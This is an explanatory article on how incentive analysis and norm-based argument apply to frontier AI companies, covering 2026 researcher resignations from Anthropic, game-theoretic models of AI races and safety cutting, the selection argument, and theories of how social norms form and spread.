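# Incentive Analysis and Norm-Based Argument in AI Safety

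## What the two kinds of argument claim

Incentive analysis and norm-based argument are two ways of reasoning about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. An incentive argument predicts or explains a company's conduct from the rewards, penalties and competitors it faces. A norm-based argument holds that the company ought to do something because of a duty, a promise, a right or a standard of responsible conduct. People who fear that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe use both, often without saying when they switch from one to the other. They mostly discuss the few frontier AI companies that train the most capable models, usually called "labs" in the field.

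Two researchers who left one of these companies, Anthropic, in late summer 2026 gave a clear example of each kind of argument. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread on the social platform X, which is reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. Three days later Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in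 safety", because a company that falls behind loses too much.

Coxon's sentence is a judgment that two companies fall short of a standard of responsible conduct. It implies that somebody is doing wrong, but it doesn't explain why the companies fall short. Benton's sentence is an explanation. It says that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, whatever the character of its staff. If Benton is right, replacing the people in charge of one company would change little.

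Coxon and Benton both used more than one kind of argument. Coxon also asked why people who think AI could kill everyone still build it, and his answer differed by company. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which explains their conduct by their beliefs rather than their incentives. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", convinced that no one else will act responsibly. Benton called it unacceptable that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. His sentence about competition also includes a judgement, since to underinvest is to invest less than one should. Explaining conduct is compatible with judging it, just as a historian can explain why a bank lent recklessly and still blame the bankers.

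Coxon writes in his thread that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, relays from an interview with the magazine WIRED that he considers Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he does not think it is cutting corners at present. These statements are consistent if he compares the two companies with each other in the interview and with an absolute standard in the thread. In the thread, he objects to both companies having entered the race at all, a choice he calls "a hubristic gamble".

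### Incentives, norms, duties and commitments

An incentive is anything that makes an act more or less rewarding for whoever decides whether to do it. Money is the obvious example, but prestige, fear of a competitor and the threat of a lawsuit also count. An incentive can influence people even if they disapprove of it.

A norm is a standard that people hold one another to, and breaching it exposes the offender to criticism. Here the word always means what people think others should do, though social scientists sometimes use it for whatever most people do. A duty is what a norm or a law requires of a particular actor. Anthropic has an unusual duty because it is a public benefit corporation, a form of company under the law of the US state of Delaware. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public,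 it must balance three things: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. The passage gives no weights, so Anthropic may not ignore any of the three, but an outsider can infer little else about how it will make a hard decision.

A commitment is a duty that an actor chooses to take on. In this field, the word covers both contracts and voluntary promises. When Anthropic commits to buy computing power from Amazon, it signs a contract that Amazon can enforce in court. A frontier AI company's voluntary commitment on safety is a public promise that no law enforces, so its staff, customers and critics decide what consequences follow a breach. A declared aim is looser still. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)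 includes Anthropic's stated aim to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Since the company itself judges when the two are in tension, an outsider would have trouble showing that it had broken its word.

### Four uses of an argument

People use arguments about AI companies to predict what a company will do, explain what it has done, assign blame for it, or recommend what someone should do next. Much confusion comes from mistaking one of these uses for another.

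Coxon made a prediction when he spoke to the news site Axios the day after his resignation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process". Only later conduct can confirm this prediction, and it is hard to test because he gave no date and did not say how much pressure it would take. A year in which Anthropic cut no corners would therefore not refute it.

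Explanations concern past conduct and are easier to come by. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, answered Coxon with his own thread, written in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, summarises his account: companies that believe their technology could cause human extinction keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But several explanations usually fit the same conduct. OpenAI might press ahead because rivals would otherwise overtake it, or because, as Coxon says, many of its people do not take the danger to heart. These explanations lead to different predictions. A frightening incident should slow the company down if disbelief is the cause, but if competition is the cause, it should change little until rivals slow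 down too.

Blame requires a standard, a breach of it, and an actor who could have done otherwise. Much of the argument over the resignations is about whether the companies could have done otherwise. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap" because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, since stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. The harder it is for a company to stop alone, the weaker the case for blaming it. Coxon's thread already contains a reply, since it describes the race as something a company accepts and could therefore refuse.

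A recommendation specifies an act, and a useful one also specifies who should carry it out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon fails to answer "the most essential question" of what people are supposed to do. The objection is partly fair. Coxon's thread does mention agreements between US companies to pace their progress, and says that preventing a global race may require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. But he didn't say who would impose a ban, or how. Benton was more definite about what the public should demand: more disclosure of how fast capabilities are growing, stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses, safety policies that meet a minimum standard, and independent assessors to check that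 they do.

### The missing premises

Suppose Anthropic ought not to train a more capable model until it knows how to align one, that is, to make it reliably act as its developers intend. We can't predict from this moral claim alone whether Anthropic will train the model. A prediction that it won't also depends on two factual claims, either of which could be false: that the people who decide at Anthropic accept this norm, and that they will follow it even if it means losing revenue, staff and position.

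Acceptance is harder to establish than it looks, because people can agree about a danger and disagree about what it obliges them to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's account of the risk. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote, as The Next Web quotes him, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also believes that Anthropic is trying its best, and he stayed. One can accept every fact in Coxon's thread and still hold that a careful company ought to remain at the frontier, so knowing that two people share the same alarm isn't enough to predict what each will do.

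An essay from Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, describes two public appeals from 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Two months later, more than 350 executives and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Within two years the companies were in what the essay calls a breakneck race for market dominance. The executives gave up very little by signing, and the statement assigned them no particular duty. Everyone shares responsibility for a global priority, so a company can believe it is honouring the statement while training its next model.

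People who seem equally worried differ in how much they are willing to give up. The essay cites a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life at 50 percent and, when asked how he could go on building it, replied that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car". Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. A company's decision is more complicated, since the people who decide on a sacrifice are seldom the only ones who make it. Where the norm requires companies to act together, willingness may not be enough. Benton points out that companies that agreed to joint restraints would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

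There is also a gap in the other direction, from what is the case to what ought to be. Philosophers associate it with David Hume, who objected to writers who slide from one to the other. For example, an analysis might claim that competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. If "too little" means only less than they would spend without rivals, the claim does not by itself support a recommendation. A recommendation also needs a premise about what is worth having, and usually another about what would work.

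People who start from nearly the same diagnosis reach different conclusions, which shows how much those premises matter. Benton starts from competition and calls for transparency and outside checks. Coxon starts from the race and calls for coordinated pacing, perhaps a ban. His former colleagues at Anthropic, as he describes them, also start from the race but conclude that they must build the technology themselves. Ethics Unwrapped finds that incentives drive researchers, companies, American states and whole nations towards speed, but takes no position on whether sound moral judgement favours or opposes rapid development. Instead, it offers advice from the Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci that the United States should prepare for the technology's impact, because the knowledge behind it has already spread around the world. Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk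 of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Tufekci's point is about feasibility, so someone who shared all of Coxon's values could accept it and give up on a ban.

### The companies and the pressures on them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. Some of its investors are also its suppliers. OpenAI's announcement *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) lists $110 billion in new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out data centres; $30 billion from Nvidia, which designs the chips; and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The company was worth $730 billion before this investment. By November it was reportedly raising another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

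Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its prospectus describes a structure meant to limit what shareholders can demand. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

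Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet and can draw on the profits of Google's older businesses. Alphabet also sells computing power to its competitor Anthropic. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, train large models too.

Revenue is the best documented of the pressures that people cite. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It has also committed to at least $475 billion in future purchases of cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It would owe much of that even if its customers used little or it paused sales for a long time, and many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. To meet these commitments, the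 company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." So the suppliers whose shares carry no votes still have leverage over Anthropic through its contracts.

Skilled staff are scarce and can leave, so they can push a company toward speed or toward caution. Shares that vest over time reward them for staying and give them a stake in a rising valuation. Researchers also want to be first, and Ethics Unwrapped suggests that few would happily wait six months while a competitor published their result. But some leave over safety, and the same essay notes that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by early 2025.

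A company's fear of its rivals depends partly on what it believes about them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. China plays a similar role for governments. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American investors and officials took it as a sign that a lead they had counted on was gone, and politicians became warier of rules that might slow domestic companies. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the incentive to push ahead is weaker than the people acting on it believe, and better information about rivals might reduce it.

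Governments can increase or reduce the pressure for speed. American states compete to attract technology companies, more often by removing rules than by adding them, and antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable mechanisms that would let competitors coordinate. Governments can also cut off revenue suddenly. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

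## How an incentive argument predicts what a company will do

Anthropic's suppliers, staff, customers and regulators push it in different directions, so listing these pressures doesn't predict what it will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to make a prediction. An analyst names the actors, lists what each can do, and assigns each actor a number, its payoff, for every combination of choices. The analyst then finds each actor's best reply, the option with the highest payoff given what the others do. If every actor is making its best reply, none can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium and predict that the actors will end up in one.

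Payoffs can reflect any incentive, not only money, so a company whose leaders fear a disaster has different payoffs from one whose leaders think the danger isn't real. The same procedure can then predict that the two companies will behave differently.

### Two companies and a possible catastrophe

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, with illustrative payoffs. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 10, while the other gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend heavily only to stay level. The table lists Company A's payoff first.

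| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If racing carries no danger, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. By racing, A gets 10 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, though both would have got 6 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest collective action problem and the game people usually have in mind when they call AI development an arms race. A mutual promise to hold back would be fragile, because either company could gain 4 by breaking it. A fine of more than 4 for racing would solve the problem, because each company would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did.

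The model can also include a catastrophe that leaves both companies with 0 and happens with probability p, whether one company races or both do. A company that races alone then gets 10 × (1 − p) on average, while each company still gets 6 if both hold back. When p is above 0.4, a company does better by holding back if its rival does too. At p = 0.5, for example, a company that breaks a mutual promise to hold back gets an average of 5 instead of 6.

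Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium for any p below 1. Against a rival that races, racing yields 4 × (1 − p) and holding back yields 2 × (1 − p), so racing always yields more. The danger cancels out of the comparison because the company faces it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its account of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

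The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer brings its own independent chance p of catastrophe, joining a race is worth 4 × (1 − p)² and holding back is worth 2 × (1 − p). Joining is then better only if p is below 0.5. Above that, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Fear of catastrophe can therefore stop a race already under way only if one more racer makes the danger noticeably worse.

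A game is a stag hunt if mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria and both players prefer mutual restraint. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each company's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If a second racer adds no danger, holding back has the higher expected payoff when that probability is above (1 − p)/(4p − 1), which is 69 percent when p is 0.45, 50 percent when p is 0.5, and 29 percent when p is 0.6.

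The threshold is what a company gains by racing alone instead of sharing in restraint, divided by the sum of that gain and what the company would lose in a catastrophe. Here that is 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to rival companies and to the United States and China. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, although people who call the race unavoidable usually stress it. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. It notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

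Remarks by company heads fit either game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint pause, since 6 is better than 4. The two games differ in whether a company would keep to the pause if its rivals did, and Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests he doubts that everyone would.

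### How a lead and enmity affect safety

Real companies also choose how much care to take, and the choice may depend on how far ahead they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Each of several teams has a randomly drawn capability, its skill at building AI, between zero and some maximum. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

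The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster affects all the teams equally. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

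Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let s be the leader's safety level, L its lead in capability, and e the enmity between them. The team behind has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the team behind then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own safety enough to overtake. It needs a safety level just under s − L, and since success would be worth 1 to it, this option is worth about s − L.

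Overtaking pays if s − L > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead must therefore keep its safety at or below L/e, its lead divided by enmity. Its payoff rises with safety, so it will choose exactly that level, or total safety if L/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so its project ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the team behind would expect a payoff of 0.3 from waiting and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so that team would overtake. If enmity were only 0.25, the leader's safety would be 0.8 with the same lead. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, measuring the lead over the second-place team.

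The formula shows how much beliefs about rivals can matter. If the paranoia Coxon described doubled a company's enmity, it would halve the safety level the company could maintain, unless the company's lead were large enough to allow total safety anyway.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

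| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The row for teams that know nothing shows most simply why the number of teams matters. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. With two evenly matched teams, each wins half the time, and the added risk of disaster is enough to keep it fully safe. With five, each wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness matters less to it and it cuts corners.

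Information is dangerous because competitors who discover that they are close have a strong reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, and it has exceptions. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67 percent chance of disaster, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own. The effect of adding teams can also reverse. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

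### Later race models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the side with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number called decisiveness that sets how much a small lead counts. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 20. In this model, letting both sides see each other's capabilities is safer than keeping them private, except when decisiveness is high. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

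*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology early or wait until they understand it better. The danger is greatest when a capable state is slightly behind a bitter enemy, because deploying early is its only chance of winning. A state far behind tends to give up, and one that has caught up has less need to take the risk, so closeness isn't always dangerous. Making a technology safer can also increase total risk in the model, since states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it.

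The number of competitors also matters in newer models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each would prefer that no one achieved AGI, but none would gain by slowing down alone.

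Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this problem for the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each could put into capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but by less, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

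Gan separates two reasons why companies move too fast. They compete for commercial leadership, and each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. How much each reason explains depends on which one the analyst removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition for leadership explains 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

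These figures illustrate a mechanism, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model put half their computing power into research, so the model can't show that real companies will race that hard. It is more useful for asking what would change if they did. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The model implies that the accord won't slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

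Companies can also watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the risk is low, two firms that start level with safety research will not pace themselves for long. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

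In their example of a moderate risk, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down so that it doesn't outpace safety research. If its rival will catch up and then slow down too, both stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, and this difference of less than 2 percent is enough to make it race.

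Pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced internal models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The longer the delay, the more tempting this is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information helps here because the firms can react to what they learn. It is harmful in many of the cases Armstrong and colleagues study because the teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more reckless.

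In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is the type that never stops. They look at cases where a firm would stop if its rival did. If firms think a rival that never stops is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When firms trust each other more, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

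### The selection argument

The models above assume that a company works out its best reply, but the selection argument doesn't need that assumption. Like Darwin's account of evolution, it explains what survives, whatever anyone intended. Safety advocates debated a full version of it in July 2024.

Staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can finance. These backers have to justify the spending. If they think a company might shelve an expensive model for ethical reasons, they are better off funding a less scrupulous rival or building a model themselves. A company that sacrifices profit therefore loses capital and drops out. The remaining companies act as profit maximisers, whatever their founders wanted.

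Proponents pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, came close to taking most of its staff and computing power, and Altman returned. Proponents expected companies to abandon their Responsible Scaling Policies, which set out precautions against catastrophic risk, once these became inconvenient, and expected profit to override corporate structures designed to protect safety. The later history of OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's pause commitment tests these forecasts. Proponents made an exception for technical safety research, because a more reliable and obedient model is also a better product.

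Anthropic's huge cloud contracts support the premise about cost. There is less evidence for selection itself, the claim that only profit maximisers survive. The examples offered in 2024 were of companies that gave in to pressure and stayed at the frontier. None was of a company that refused, lost its funding and dropped out. The examples show that backers have influence, which is a weaker claim.

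Critics replied that few markets are that competitive. A company with a strong position can make some sacrifices. Apple, for example, promised to make its supply chain carbon neutral, and the critics expected it to keep that promise and stay ahead. If leaders and researchers at every frontier company share a concern about safety, the companies may all give up some profit without any of them falling behind. This reply depends on every competitor sharing the concern, since one that doesn't could take the business the others give up.

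Another reply was that investors had already backed companies that didn't seem to pursue only profit. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and Anthropic had a legal duty to consider the public benefit. This counts against the claim that investors fund only companies that clearly pursue maximum profit. But a cap costs investors nothing until profits reach it, and they may have accepted it because they believed that would never happen or that the company would later change the cap.

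Critics also argued that safety can be profitable. A serious accident or misuse of a model could drive away customers and staff and bring in regulators, and that risk might make a company more careful as its models become more powerful. The argument is persuasive for harms that people can trace to one company in time to punish it. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would destroy the company along with everyone else, because no customer or court would be left to penalise it.

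Selection also depends on what the market and the law reward. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies don't compete by cutting safety because regulators can reject a drug that hasn't been extensively tested, courts can impose huge damages, and patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. Careless companies are therefore the ones likely to drop out of that industry. AI had few of these protections in 2025, and customers struggled to judge whether a model was safe. The selection argument therefore supports changing the rules more than it supports assuming that companies will behave badly under any rules.

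### Where the predictions go wrong

An incentive argument fails if its payoffs are wrong, and the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that racing benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026), founder of the research group AI Impacts, imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, but none knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace thinks this matters because companies use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination by claiming that their rivals will never stop.

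Grace (2022) had made the point with numbers a few years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that any building carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, so it's better to refrain if the other side does. If the other side builds, a player loses 10 by refraining and an average of only 6 by building, so it's better to build. With these payoffs, building is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and it is never the better choice above 90 percent.

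In a more elaborate model of Grace's, the chance of doom from unaligned AI is only 7 percent, the opponent is putting everything into speed, and half of any safety work a player does also benefits the opponent. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because a safer AI in the opponent's hands is worth more than an unsafe victory. Grace concludes that the right choice is sensitive to many uncertain quantities, not that racing is always a mistake. Anyone who argues that companies must race therefore has to supply those quantities.

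Analysts can also get the direction of an incentive right but exaggerate its strength. Grace notes that societies have slowed many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy and human genetic modification. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Profitable ideas can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that a large possible profit isn't always enough to get something built quickly, but they are weak evidence about a race for superintelligence because none of them involved a rival who might take over the world.

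An analyst who has the payoffs right may still be unable to predict what companies will do. In a stag hunt, the same payoffs can lead to either a race or a pause, depending on what each company expects the others to do. Past conduct, communication, outside monitoring and repeated claims that a race is inevitable can all affect those expectations. Predicting a race from these payoffs alone means assuming that the companies expect each other to race, which is the hardest part to establish.

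Treating a company as a single actor can also be misleading. During the crisis at OpenAI in 2023, the board, the staff and Microsoft wanted different things, and the outcome depended on which of them could carry out its threats. Individuals may also weigh the outcomes differently from the company, which an analyst who uses the company's profits as the payoff would miss. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that for someone who would otherwise die of old age, building superintelligence soon might bring an almost endless life. If that person thought winning was as good as doom was bad, the threshold for restraint would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent.

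An observer can find an incentive to explain almost anything after it has happened. If a company publishes a safety policy, the observer can say that it wanted to keep regulators away. If the company later drops the policy, the observer can say that it had become too expensive. Both explanations may be true, but an argument that fits either event does not help anyone predict which will happen. To make a prediction, an analyst has to state the payoffs beforehand and say what evidence would count against the argument. Evidence against the selection argument would be a frontier company that repeatedly gave up substantial revenue for safety, without any law requiring it, and still kept its funding and its place at the frontier.

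## How a moral claim changes what a company does

A company's behavior depends partly on what its people want and what others are willing to punish, and a moral claim can change both. An argument meant to do this has four parts: a standard, a finding that someone has breached it, a demand, and an audience able to respond.

In spring 2018, Google employees wrote a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reprints the text. The employees argued from the standard that Google "should not be in the business of war", and considered its work on Maven a breach of that standard. They demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare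 technology". They addressed the letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, who had the power to do both.

In 2023, company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't specify what companies should do, so nobody could later show that a signatory had failed to respond.

### Why people follow a norm

People often accept a standard and still ignore it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains when they will act on one in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She is concerned with situations like the prisoner's dilemma. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

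- They know the rule and know that it applies.
- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too.

Some people conform because they think the others' expectation is legitimate. Others also need to believe that the group might punish or reward them.

On this definition, a norm exists once enough people have the conditional preference, but they act on it only when they believe the conditions hold. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone obeys it. Demis Hassabis, for example, has said he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. If he meant it, he already has the preference but does not expect his competitors to pause. Further warnings about the danger would then do little to change his conduct, but evidence that rivals would stop might change it a lot.

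Bicchieri also works out how a norm changes a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for a player who cares only about money and for one who follows a norm of cooperation.

| Outcome | Cares only about money | Follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| Only this player cooperates | 4 | 4 |

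A selfish player faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and defects. A norm follower does better by cooperating with someone who cooperates and defecting against someone who defects, so two norm followers are in a stag hunt. A shared norm can therefore make cooperation the better choice when others cooperate, as a shared fear of catastrophe can. This cooperation is just as fragile, because people go back to selfish play when they find that others aren't complying. In Bicchieri's terms, a moral rule need not depend on what others do, so a person who holds one may follow it even when others don't.

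People can punish a breach only if they can see it. Bicchieri observes that people who can hide what they do may endorse a norm in public and break it in private, or avoid the situations to which it applies. Her example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. Companies can similarly keep a contract quiet, or describe the work as something the norm doesn't cover.

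### How a norm spreads

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) study how new norms arise among states, chiefly votes for women and the laws of war. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, norm emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few states to adopt a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention through it. In the second stage, the norm cascade, other states follow even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to conform, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

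A norm can spread much faster in the second stage than in the first. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the following twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink find that the tipping point between the two stages rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted a norm, and many norms never reach it. Some states are also critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For example, a ban on land mines needs the support of countries that make them.

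A threshold of one third means little in an industry with a handful of frontier companies, but the idea of a critical adopter still applies, and may matter even more than it did for land mines. The land mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, and each country that joined made some people safer. A norm against racing to superintelligence, however, could fail entirely because of one determined company.

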